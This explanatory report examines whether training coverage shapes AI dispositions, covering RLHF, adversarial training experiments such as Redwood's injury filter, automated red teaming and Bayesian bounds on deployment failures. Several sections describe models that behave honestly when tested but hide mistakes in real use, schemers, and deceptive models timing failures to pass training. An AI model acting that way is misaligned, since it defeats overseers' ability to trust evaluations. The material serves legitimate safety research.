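# Counterfactual coverage and whether training shapes AI dispositions

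## What would it mean for training to shape a disposition?

Counterfactual coverage is how much of the range of possible situations developers sample when they train an artificial intelligence (AI) system, including situations they invent and situations they design to make the system fail. This matters for AI safety because developers cannot train a system in every situation it will meet after release, so they rely on its good behaviour carrying over to new ones.

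A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across a range of possible situations, including ones that never occur. A wine glass is fragile even if it spends its whole existence in a cupboard. Similarly, when people call an AI assistant honest, they are making a claim about how it would answer questions that no one has asked yet. Training on a wide range of situations might produce such a tendency, or it might instead produce a long list of separately learned answers, with nothing in particular governing the situations in between.

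### One step of training

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities, and even a fairly small model has several billion of them. Developers first fit the weights to a large amount of text, then train the model further on how to behave.

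A common method for this later stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the standard form that *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, a training step begins with a prompt s, which the algorithm draws from a distribution of prompts P(s). The model, which goes by the name of "policy" here and by the symbol π, produces an output a. A separate reward model, fitted beforehand to comparisons between pairs of outputs, gives the output a score R(s, a), and the algorithm subtracts a penalty if the policy has drifted far from its starting point. Finally the algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Leaving the penalty aside, the quantity that training pushes up is an average:

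J = E[R(s, a)], with s drawn from P(s) and a drawn from π.

A training signal is any reward, penalty or target output that an algorithm uses to compute an update to the model. In supervised fine-tuning, the signal is a target output, a text that the model learns to reproduce.

P(s) determines which situations training covers. A situation with zero probability under P(s) adds nothing to the average, so J stays the same however badly the model would behave there. These situations, which training never sampled, make up the tail. The most important of them are the rare cases in which failure would be serious.

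Training can also miss behaviours within the situations it samples, because when a model learns from its own outputs, only the outputs it happens to produce are scored. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) illustrates this with an experiment on two base models of about seven billion parameters, which had no safety training. They went through the same reinforcement learning as their instruction-tuned counterparts, in an environment that rewarded harmful behaviour. Both base models developed high levels of harmful exploitation, while chat models of the same size showed little or none. The paper attributes the difference to safety training, which had made harmful outputs so improbable that they rarely occurred and could be reinforced. But outputs that never occur are never penalised either, so including a situation in training doesn't guarantee that the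 worst the model could do in it has been scored.

### Coverage and reach

A model uses the same weights in every situation, so an update that the training algorithm computes from one prompt can change the model's output on any other prompt. This report uses "reach" to mean how far that change extends, which is distinct from which prompts the algorithm sampled.

The mathematics of a single step keeps coverage and reach apart. Suppose the algorithm trains on a situation x with target output y, and the question is what happens at another situation x′. The algorithm moves the weights a small distance η in the direction that lowers the error on x. The model's raw scores at x′ depend on those weights too, so they shift. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, splits the resulting change in the model's log-probabilities into a product of parts, which to a first approximation is

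Δ log π(x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y).

G is the gap between the model's current prediction at x and the target, and it drives the update. K measures how similar x and x′ are to the network, based on how far their scores depend on the same weights in the same way. A converts a change in raw scores into a change in log-probabilities. Training on x has no effect on the model's predictions at x′ if K is zero, but changes them if K is large, even though the algorithm never sampled x′.

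Suppose a toy model has one weight for each of three features a situation may have: the user asks a direct question, the truth is unwelcome, and the work involves tools. The model's score for readiness to admit a problem is the sum of the weights for the features present. One update on a situation where the user asks a direct question and the truth is unwelcome raises those two weights by 1 each, so the score there rises by 2. The score rises by 1 in a situation where the truth is unwelcome and the work involves tools, because the two situations share one feature. The score doesn't change where tool use is the only feature present.

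Researchers can't read the reach directly from a real model. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) calls computing K directly infeasible for a model with, say, seven billion parameters, because it requires multiplying two matrices that each have one dimension equal to the number of parameters. Researchers instead test the model on situations they kept out of training.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes such a measurement. Its safety training taught a model to respect an overall allowance while doing profitable work. On 24 new tasks, the trained model committed fewer profitable violations across various allowance sizes and wordings of the rule. It also showed this restraint under a different kind of rule, which gave each account its own allowance and barred it from using what the others had left over. When the experimenters widened the permission, the model used the extra allowance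 and did nearly as much legitimate work as a model trained only on the task. This last test is the most informative, because a model that had only learned to do less would have left the extra allowance unused.

How far a trained behaviour generalises also depends on the content of the training material. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that training on the reason for a behaviour can make the behaviour generalise better. It also found that later, harmless fine-tuning could erase a trained behaviour while leaving the model's abilities intact. So what training instils is a property of the weights at a given time and may not survive further training.

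### What a disposition is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls philosophers' simple first answer to what it takes to have a disposition the simple conditional analysis. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed it. On this analysis, a thing is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M if C were the case, where C is the stimulus condition and M is the manifestation. For example, a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it. The conditional is counterfactual because it concerns a case that may never occur, and no record of past behaviour settles it by itself.

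A glass packed in foam is a problem for the simple analysis. It would not break if struck, but most people would still call it fragile, and its fragility is the reason for the foam. Philosophers call the foam a mask because it leaves the disposition in place but blocks the process that leads from stimulus to manifestation. An output filter on a chat service does the same thing. The model would still write dangerous instructions, but the filter stops them before they reach the user. Someone who applied the simple analysis to the service as a whole would conclude that nothing in it is disposed to write them.

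The analysis can also err in the other direction. David Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that is not at all fragile but is within earshot of a man who hates styrofoam and tears it apart whenever he hears the distinctive sound it makes when struck. The dish would break if struck, but only because the man would tear it apart.

Lewis proposed that an object has a disposition only if it has an intrinsic property that, if kept for long enough, would join with the stimulus to cause the manifestation. For a language model, the natural candidate for this property lies in the weights. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly suggests that a network would hold standing beliefs in its weights and momentarily active ones in its activations, the temporary values it computes while processing an input. Lewis's repair was aimed at devices that change an object's dispositions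 at the moment of the test. It does not obviously deal with masks, since the packed glass keeps its molecular structure when struck and still survives.

None of this requires a view about whether an AI system has a mind. Some philosophers hold that believing or desiring something just is having a suitable set of dispositions, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds that almost all the theories it surveys would allow language agents to have beliefs and desires. The question about training does not depend on either claim. Honesty, in the sense at issue here, is a propensity, which is the term Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) use in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* for a model's behavioural tendencies. They contrast propensity with capability. For example, a model may be able to explain how to make a weapon but have no tendency to do so.

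### A suitable proportion of cases

One way to save the conditional analysis is to make the stimulus more specific, so that fragile things are those that would break if dropped from exactly one metre, through air of a specified density, onto a surface of a specified hardness. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman argued in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008) that no single conditional is adequate. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, sets out their main examples. A sturdy concrete block has one weak corner, and landing on it at the right angle and with the right force sets off a chain reaction that breaks the block. The chosen conditional may specify exactly those conditions, yet nobody would call the block fragile. A crystal glass may survive one particular kind of fall and still be fragile. Fragility also comes in degrees, which a single conditional can't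 capture because it is either true or false.

Their alternative counts cases. A C-case is one specific way in which the stimulus condition could come about, and a thing is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M in a suitable proportion of the C-cases. For a finite list of cases one can write this as

share = Σ w(c) · m(c), with the weights w(c) adding up to 1,

where m(c) is 1 if the thing would M in case c and 0 if it would not. The disposition is present when the share reaches some threshold, which depends on the context. The glass stays fragile inside its foam, because the case with foam is one among very many.

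Vetter's own contribution to the account fits language models well. She describes an object that has a 99% chance of breaking and a 1% chance of surviving in every case where it is dropped. On the standard reading, "it would break" is true of a case only if the object breaks in all the closest possible worlds where that case obtains. Since the object survives in some of those worlds, "it would break" is false of every case, and the object is not fragile at all, which is absurd. Vetter's remedy is to make each case maximally specific, down to a complete history of the world, so that each case settles whether the object breaks. Language models commonly choose their tokens at random according to computed probabilities, so the same prompt may draw 99 honest answers and one lie. On Vetter's reading, each of those runs is a separate case.

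The proportion account depends on the weights w(c), which are hard to justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there are infinitely many cases, and that it is hard to see what non-arbitrary standard could compare the sizes of such sets or decide how much remote cases should count. An AI developer faces this choice in practice, since a bizarre prompt counts for almost nothing if the weights follow ordinary use but may decide the matter if they follow likely harm. Two people who choose different weights could therefore agree about every output a model would ever give and still disagree about whether it is disposed to be honest.

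On this account, training shapes a disposition when it changes the share of cases, including those outside training, in which the model would respond in a certain way. An assistant that already answered honestly in nearly all cases before its latest round of training has an honest disposition, but that round did not shape that disposition.

### Why a disposition may not be enough for safety

On this account, a system can have a disposition and still fail to show it in some cases, but such failures are often incompatible with safety. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young observe in passing that a few deviations from good behaviour may strongly affect the overall verdict on safety. An assistant that is honest in 99.99% of conversations has an honest disposition by any ordinary standard, yet it will deceive someone about a thousand times in ten million conversations. Those deceptions may be tolerable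 if they concern recipes, but not if they concern the state of a reactor.

Attackers make the problem worse because they choose the case. The concrete block is not fragile, but a person who knows about its weak corner can break it on the first attempt. Jailbreaks exploit similar weaknesses in models. They are inputs chosen to make a model produce what its developers trained it not to produce. High-stakes use may require that m(c) equals 1 for every case c in some critical set, whatever the share over all cases.

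The range of cases also changes after release. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) points out that developers evaluate behaviour on finite sets of prompts, scenarios and attacks, then deploy systems into settings where new tools, laws, incentives and adversaries keep appearing. Some of the rare cases a system will face therefore do not exist yet during training.

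### The thesis in a weak and a strong form

The weak form of the coverage thesis is that wide coverage is evidence that training shaped a disposition. This can be true despite exceptions, as long as wide coverage makes a disposition more likely. The thesis has some theoretical support. Any training process has an inductive bias, meaning that it tends to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well, and Ren argues that networks tend to learn simpler and more structured patterns more easily. A single rule of honesty is simpler than thousands of unrelated corrections, so the more varied the situations, the more training should favor the rule over the corrections.

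The strong form holds that wide coverage itself makes a signal shape a disposition, and that a signal with narrow coverage only trains particular responses. This claim is much easier to refute, since either a narrow signal with a broad effect or a wide signal that left only local corrections would count against it. The difference between coverage and reach is also a problem for the strong form, because P(s) determines which situations supply an update, but the effect everywhere else depends on K, which P(s) alone does not determine.

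### An assistant that passes a hundred tests

Suppose developers train an assistant to be honest in 100 situations. In one, a user asks whether a weak business plan is any good. In another, a user asks whether the assistant read all of a long document. After training, the assistant answers honestly in all 100. At least three different models would have this record.

After training, one model may have a hundred or so patches, learned corrections that each hold only near the situations trained on. Another may have a broad trait, a learned tendency that governs behaviour across situations unlike those trained on. A third may have a conditional policy, which produces good behaviour when the situation looks like training or testing and different behaviour elsewhere.

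In situation 101, the assistant has spent the night using software tools to move a company's customer records to another database, and has lost forty of them. In the morning, the manager asks how it went. None of the 100 training situations involved tools or a mistake by the assistant.

The model with the broad trait reports the lost records. The patched model does whatever it would have done without the honesty training, because no patch covers this case. It might report the loss, if its earlier training favored that, or it might claim complete success. The model with the conditional policy reports the loss if the scene looks like a test and hides it if the company looks real.

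| Model | Close variant of a trained situation, in a test | Situation 101, in a test | Situation 101, in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of patches | Honest | Unconstrained | Unconstrained |
| Broad trait | Honest | Honest | Honest |
| Conditional policy | Honest | Honest | Dishonest |

More training on the same 100 situations would not separate the patched model, the conditional policy and the broad trait. Once a model gives the target answer in all of them, the gap G is close to zero and so is the update. Held-out tests can expose the patched model if they differ enough from the training situations. But if a test is recognisable as a test, a model with the conditional policy gives the same honest answer as one with the broad trait, even when the content is unfamiliar.

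A similar division appears in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. It distinguishes "kludges", which pursue a collection of proxies tuned to the training situations, from "fitness-seekers", which seek reward or continued influence as an end in itself, and "schemers", which seek influence to serve some other long-term goal. According to the post, all three behave alike in training but may behave very differently in deployment. Kludges are close to patches, and a schemer would be one way to get a conditional policy. The post's list does not include an honest broad trait. It covers the motives most favored by selection, which would include cheating wherever that increases reward.

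Philosophers would dispute whether the conditional policy contains an honest disposition. Sungho Choi considered an object with the microstructure of a fragile glass and another internal property that would destroy that microstructure if the object were struck. He denied that the object is fragile, though several critics have rejected his view. By Choi's reasoning, a model whose own weights switch its honesty off in real use is not honest there. The proportion account gives much the same result if the weights w(c) reflect real use, where tests are a small share of cases. The model does have a disposition to be honest when tested, and that was the only disposition the 100 situations could reveal.

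Real models have produced this kind of ambiguous record. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which standard reinforcement learning from human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat evaluations but left it misaligned in agentic tasks, where a model acts through tools over many steps. Training could have patched the model's behavior only in chat situations, or the model could have a policy of behaving well only in chat. The two explanations call for different remedies. If the model was patched, adding agentic situations to the training set would supply the missing patches, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs on which the model currently fails, can find where they are missing. But a model with a policy of behaving well only in training would also behave well in the added situations, as long as they looked like training.

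## How does adversarial training choose the situations it trains on?

Ordinary training draws its situations from a distribution P(s) that developers fix in advance. Adversarial training adds a search for inputs on which the current model fails. A person or an algorithm runs the search, developers train the model on the inputs it finds, and the search starts again on the changed model. The training set therefore depends on which inputs the search may consider, how good it is at finding failures, and who decides what counts as a failure.

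### The min-max objective

Researchers first developed adversarial training for image classifiers, networks that assign a picture a label such as "panda". In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples, pictures that a network mislabels because of changes too small for a person to notice. They also observed that training on such pictures made networks more robust, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018).

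*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014) introduced a way to produce these pictures with little computation. The fast gradient sign method computes whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the network's error, then shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount in the direction that increases it. In the paper's best-known example, a classifier labelled a picture as a panda with 57.7% confidence before the change and as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after it.

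Three years later Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, and D is the distribution the pictures come from. The loss L measures how wrong the network's output is, and θ stands for the network's weights. S is the set of allowed changes to a picture, such as all changes that move no pixel by more than ε, and δ is one such change.

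The inner "max" in the formula finds the allowed change that does the most damage to a given picture. The expectation E averages that damage over pictures, and the "min" finds the weights that make the average as small as possible. If S contained only the change that leaves the picture as it is, this would be ordinary training.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

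1. The algorithm starts from a random allowed change to a digit and takes 40 small steps, each in the direction that increases the loss. Whenever a pixel leaves the allowed range, the algorithm pulls it back.
2. The altered digit keeps its original label, on the assumption that the change is too small to turn, say, a 3 into an 8.
3. The algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered digit.
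4. When the digit comes up again, the algorithm searches afresh, because the updated network has different weak points.

The worst change may differ after each update, so it isn't obvious that step 3 makes progress on the full objective. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the direction that lowers the loss at the worst input also lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly, but in the experiments the worst-case loss still fell steadily.

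If the inner maximum is small for a picture, no allowed change to that picture can fool the network. But the algorithm finds a damaging change without proving that it is the most damaging one. Mądry and colleagues checked for worse changes by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses were close together, which suggests that the search was not missing any much worse changes nearby, though they acknowledge that isolated ones could exist.

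A weak search can defeat the purpose of adversarial training. Networks trained against the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues with a large ε learned to handle the narrow set of pictures that this method produces, but had no resistance to the multi-step search. The training had only patched the networks against the one-step method, and more training of the same kind would not have revealed this.

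Training against the stronger search worked much better. An ordinary digit network scored 99.2% on unaltered digits and 6.4% under the one-step attack. The adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on unaltered digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack in the test suite. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, an adversarially trained network scored 87.3% and 45.8% respectively. The adversarially trained digit network also withstood many changes whose size was limited in a different way than in training. But its accuracy dropped sharply once changes were slightly larger than the 0.3 limit it had trained on.

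### How one altered input can change behaviour everywhere

A linear model shows why training on a few altered inputs can have a very long reach. Suppose a classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the products and answers "yes" if the total is positive. One strong feature has weight 1 and value 1. A hundred weak features each have weight 0.1 and value 0.1. The score is

1 × 1 + 100 × (0.1 × 0.1) = 2,

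and "yes" is the correct answer. Now let an adversary shift every feature by up to 0.25. The most damaging choice is to lower all of them, which reduces the score by

0.25 × (1 + 100 × 0.1) = 2.75.

The score falls to −0.75 and the answer flips. Lowering one weak feature reduces the score by only 0.025, but lowering a hundred reduces it by 2.5. Without the weak features, the score would start at 1 and the same shift would lower it by only 0.25, so the answer would not change.

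Adversarial training moves the weights in that direction. In the altered input, the strong feature is 0.75 and each weak feature is −0.15, so the weak features now count against the correct answer. An update that raises the score on this input increases the strong weight and reduces the weak ones. With a step size of 0.5, the strong weight becomes 1.375 and each weak weight becomes 0.025. After this one update on one example, the score on the original input is 1.625. The worst shift lowers it by about 0.97, so the answer stays correct.

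The effect extends beyond that example. An adversary who can shift every feature by ε can lower a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum is the same for every input. So when training shrinks the weak weights, it reduces how far such a shift can lower the score on any input, including inputs that nobody sampled.

This guarantee limits the model's sensitivity but doesn't make its answers correct. If something hides the strong feature in an input, that feature's value is 0, while the weak features still have the value 0.1. The original model scores 1 and answers correctly, but a model without the weak features scores 0 and has no basis for choosing an answer. Adversarial training seems to reduce accuracy in real networks in a similar way. The large CIFAR10 network in Mądry and colleagues' experiments classified 95.2% of unaltered photographs correctly after ordinary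 training, but 87.3% after adversarial training.

Unlike a linear model, a deep network can also bend its decision boundary around each training input separately, so a correction in one place need not apply elsewhere. The example proves that training on finitely many inputs can change behaviour everywhere, but whether it does so in a language model is an empirical question.

### Why alignment researchers took up the method

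Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that good average performance is not enough for powerful systems, because a single catastrophic failure may do irreversible damage. The average score can be nearly perfect despite such a failure. Suppose an output scores 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it is catastrophic, and the model fails in one of a million equally likely situations. The average score J is then 0.999999, which leaves ordinary training very little to correct, even though the worst-case score is 0.

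Christiano distinguished benign failures, in which a system handles a new situation badly, from malign ones, in which it keeps acting competently but pursues an unintended goal. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to rule out benign failures in the worst case. He was more hopeful about ruling out malign failures, provided that the overseer was smarter than the model and could recognise a malign output when shown one. The aim would then be a model that never produces an output the overseer would call catastrophic.

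He also acknowledged that a search can always miss something, which is the main weakness of adversarial training. In his hypothetical example, finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so the 20th takes about 12 days and the 30th about 34 years. The world is far more complex than any training procedure, so it will keep producing failures that the search never reached. Most of his suggested remedies make the search easier, for instance by using interpretability tools to point it towards likely failures or by letting the adversary disturb the model's internal computation directly.

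### The injury experiment at Redwood Research

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried the method on a project that Christiano had proposed. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe a setting with a measure of ordinary performance and a kind of failure that must never happen in deployment. They assumed that people could recognise such a failure in any example they were shown, but that checking every output after release would cost too much.

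The experiment used physical injury in fiction as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. The system received three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth without introducing an injury to any character. One language model proposed continuations. A second, much smaller model of 304 million parameters estimated the probability that each continuation contained an injury and filtered out those above a threshold. An injury that the filter let through counted as a catastrophe.

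The team first trained the filter on 166,210 labelled snippets based on fan fiction, then attacked it in three rounds, retraining it as they went. In the first round, contractors wrote injurious passages by hand that the filter rated as safe, which supplied 1,492 training examples. In the second, GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrased the successful passages to produce another 12,514. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the filter's score and suggested replacements, which added 4,904 more. To keep the comparison fair, the team removed one ordinary snippet from the training set for each adversarial one it added.

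| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in a random test | 2 | 2 |
| Average time for a contractor to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Safe snippets rejected in the random test | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time it took to find a failure, but it made no visible difference to the failure rate on random inputs, though a test with only two misses could hardly have shown one. The low failure rate came mostly from the strict threshold, which the team set at around 0.2% estimated probability of injury. The team estimated that even before adversarial training, about 0.003% of filtered outputs contained an injury, compared with about 2.5% of unfiltered ones. The strict threshold did little harm to quality, since raters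 preferred the filtered continuations to unfiltered ones almost half the time.

Training against one attack gave some protection against others. Each round of training made the tool-assisted attack slower, including the rounds before the tool's examples entered the training set. The final filter also caught most of the passages that contractors had aimed at earlier versions. Passages that fooled the final filter fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, which suggests that most of its remaining failures predated the training.

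After publication, the team decided that its first account had been too positive. The team had hoped for a filter that never failed as far as anyone could tell, and had fallen well short of that goal. In around 40 minutes, one team member used the rewriting tool to construct a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the filter put the probability of injury at 0.10%.

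The team explained that it had told contractors to push the filter's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the passage, so most of them wrote borderline cases, such as a remark implying that somebody had slit a throat the day before. The training set therefore contained few of the blatant injuries that mattered most. The team had also retrained the filter only once while collecting examples with the tool, and many contractors found a simple tactic and used it repeatedly.

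For these reasons the team suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the filter learning to recognise signs of contractors' passages, without becoming more reliable elsewhere. If so, the doubled search time is weak evidence of a broad trait, because fixing only the contractors' favourite tactics could also have produced it. The experiment doesn't rule out better results from adversarial training. The filter was small, and it had barely learned from the adversarial examples, since at an ordinary threshold of 50% it still called over 99% of held-out tool-assisted passages safe.

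### Replacing human attackers with models

At 13 minutes per failure, people can't find millions of failures. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues proposed having language models do the search. One model, the attacker, writes test inputs, the target model responds, and a classifier judges whether the response is harmful. The attacker can start from a plain instruction or from examples of earlier successes. Researchers can also train it to imitate successful inputs, or train it by reinforcement learning with the classifier's verdict as the reward.

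Reinforcement learning rewards an attacker for repeating one successful kind of input, so it can produce a large training set that covers very little. Perez and colleagues countered this by penalizing the attacker for drifting away from the original model, and the inputs became noticeably less varied when they reduced the strength of the penalty from 0.4 to 0.3. Later researchers added explicit rewards for diversity or collected tactics from real users' conversations.

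The classifier also limits coverage, since the attacker only learns to cause failures that the classifier can detect. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA point out that an attacker trained against a classifier that recognises many kinds of harm may still end up producing only inputs that elicit profanity. They also note that most such classifiers were built to detect offensive or criminal content and were trained on few examples of newer problems, such as leaks of private data by systems that use software tools.

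Their alternative is an attacker that is given its goal in ordinary language. For each goal, a large model writes specific examples, ways to disguise a request, and a marking guide for judging the target's response. The attacker, an eight-billion-parameter model called Qwen3-8B, is then trained by reinforcement learning. It receives the lowest reward for unusable output, slightly more for a well-formed attack that fails, and a high reward for one that succeeds according to the marking guide.

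Padmakumar and colleagues held some goals out of training and wrote 29,400 test prompts for them. They judged success on these goals with separate detectors from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models, which had played no part in training. The trained attackers succeeded more often than the original Qwen3-8B on both the training goals and the held-out goals. So skill at finding failures can carry over to new kinds of failure, which means broad searches take much less effort. But a person still has to think of each goal and describe it, and the search will miss a failure that nobody has thought of unless the attacker comes across it by accident.

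### The dispute over learned concepts

Adversarial examples are troubling because a network can be nearly perfect on ordinary inputs and still get nearly identical ones wrong. Mądry and colleagues took this to mean that current models are "not learning the underlying concepts in a robust manner". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, argued more broadly in an exchange with Christiano that training for some behaviour X produces something that mostly conforms to X but is full of strange irregularities, which he called squiggles. He saw adversarial examples as the form squiggles take in present networks.

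Justin Gilmer and colleagues produced a clear example of such an irregularity. They trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in many dimensions. After a million training points, the network made no errors on ten million random samples. But the boundary it had learned was a slightly wrong ellipsoid that crossed one sphere or the other along most of its axes, so there were points it would misclassify. Although the correct rule was very simple, training produced a different rule that fitted the data just as well.

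Greater ability doesn't reliably remove the problem either. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI reports training an attacker against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The attacker was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. FAR.AI acknowledges that a result in Go may not generalise. But Go programs train by playing to beat an opponent, so one might have expected them to be unusually hard to exploit.

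Other researchers think adversarial examples reveal less about a network's concepts. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave in a largely linear way, so many tiny shifts add up, as they do in the example with a hundred weak features. There is now evidence against this account as a description of real networks. If it were right, a picture and its altered version should lie in a single region where the network is exactly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they lie in different regions, with more changes of region along the adversarial direction than along a random one. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the weak features are real patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice. On their view, the network has learned something true about the data, though not what its developers meant by "panda".

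Scale may also close some of the gap. When shape and texture conflict, people go by shape about 96% of the time. An image model with 22 billion parameters did so 87% of the time, far closer to people than earlier networks were. It is unclear how much of this came from size alone, since the model's developers may have been working towards that measure. The model may also still differ from people in other ways that nobody has measured.

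Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that, even if networks have squiggles, safety requires only that the model never chooses actions that are well designed to break the process meant to correct it. The model doesn't have to match a complicated concept exactly. He thought that a very large range of models would have this property on every input, squiggles included, and that training could look for a capable model within that range.

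On the proportion account, the sphere network has a disposition to classify correctly, and its errors are exceptions, like the weak corner of the concrete block. Yudkowsky considers even such exceptions fatal, because he expects a powerful system's own optimisation to act as a search for them.

The Redwood result is weak evidence on this question. Its filter failed mostly because it didn't recognize that a passage described an injury, and a model with good aims could make the same mistake. But a model needs competence to deceive an operator or disable a safeguard, and it can avoid doing either just by refraining. The Redwood team also concluded that it should have picked a task in which only a capable model could cause the catastrophe.

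## What does a finite number of trained situations guarantee about the rest?

Developers can train a system on only finitely many situations, however well a search chooses them, and a released system can meet far more than anyone could list. Good behavior in every trained situation does not by itself limit what the system does in the others. Any guarantee about those needs a further assumption, either about which rules training tends to produce or about how the trained situations relate to the rest.

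### Seven situations out of eight

Suppose situations differ in only three ways: whether the user asks a direct question, whether the truth is unwelcome, and whether the work involves tools. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible situations. A rule specifies whether an assistant admits or hides a problem in each one, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Developers train the assistant on every situation except the one where all three are true, and it learns to admit the problem in all seven.

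Two of the 256 rules fit this record. The assistant either always admits the problem or admits it except when all three features are present. Both rules give the same behaviour on everything in the training set, so which one the model learns depends on the inductive bias of the training process. A process biased toward short rules would produce the first, because the second needs an extra clause. A process that changes the starting model as little as possible might keep the exception if the starting model already hid problems when all three features were present.

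Each new training situation halves the number of rules that fit. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 situations, so training on a million of them leaves 48,576 untrained and 2⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ rules that fit. In any one of the untrained situations, the AI admits the problem under exactly half of these rules and hides it under the other half. Someone who considered all the remaining rules equally likely would therefore learn nothing about the untrained situations from training on 95% of the total. The number of possible real prompts is far larger. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of just 20 tokens.

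The Alignment Research Center's post *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a starker example. An observer checks a hundred inputs to a network, each a string of n bits, and the output is 1 every time. The observer also has a rough argument that the average output is 0, but no explanation for the hundred results. According to the post, an estimate based purely on deduction should put the average at 100/2ⁿ, as though every unchecked output were 0, while an estimate based on sampling would put it at 1. The sampling estimate is much bolder, but it is reasonable if the observer picked the inputs at random, because a random sample is unlikely to be very unrepresentative.

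### A clean record and the cases after it

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, used random sampling to estimate the risk that remains after training in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). Let p be the probability that a model behaves acceptably in one case. Suppose p is the same in training and deployment, and the cases are independent. Because p is unknown, Hubinger starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

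The chance of n acceptable cases in a row is pⁿ. By Bayes' rule, after such a record the probability density of p is proportional to pⁿ, and scaling it so that the total is 1 gives (n + 1)pⁿ. The chance that the next m cases are all acceptable too is the average of pᵐ under this density:

∫₀¹ pᵐ (n + 1)pⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

The chance of at least one failure in deployment is whatever remains:

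1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) = m/(n + m + 1).

One can check this one case at a time. After n clean cases, the chance that the next is clean is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If that case is clean, the chance for the following one is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. The chance that the next m cases are all clean is the product of m such fractions. Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

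With a million clean training cases, the formula gives these risks:

| Cases in deployment | Chance of at least one failure | Chance of at least two failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 9.1% | 0.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 25% |
| 10,000,000 | 91% | 83% |

Keeping the risk of even one failure below 1% takes about 99 clean cases for every case in deployment. Developers usually have far more use after release than testing before it. The last column shows a lower risk for systems that can survive one failure. Hubinger also examined such systems and found that the guarantee improves significantly if a disaster requires several failures. When deployment is small compared with training, the chance of two failures is roughly the square of the chance of one.

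The formula changes very little for a model that fails on purpose. Hubinger considered a deceptive model that can't tell training from deployment, and so misbehaves at random. To maximise its chance of passing training and then misbehaving at least once, it would choose the p that maximises pⁿ(1 − pᵐ), which gives pᵐ = n/(n + m). Once the model has passed training, its chance of misbehaving at least once in deployment is therefore m/(n + m).

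The uniform prior matters much more. It assigns zero probability to a model that never fails, since p = 1 is a single point. Suppose we instead assign 50% to a model that never fails and spread the other 50% uniformly. A million clean cases are certain if the model never fails, but have only about a one in a million chance under the uniform part. After a million clean cases, the risk of a failure in the next million is therefore about one in two million, compared with 50% on Hubinger's prior.

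A conditional policy would undo this improvement. Suppose the prior gives 49% to a model that never fails, 1% to a conditional policy that behaves well throughout training and badly afterwards, and 50% to the uniform part. The model that never fails and the conditional policy are both certain to produce a clean record, so seeing one leaves the ratio between them at 49 to 1. The risk stays near 2% however many clean cases developers add.

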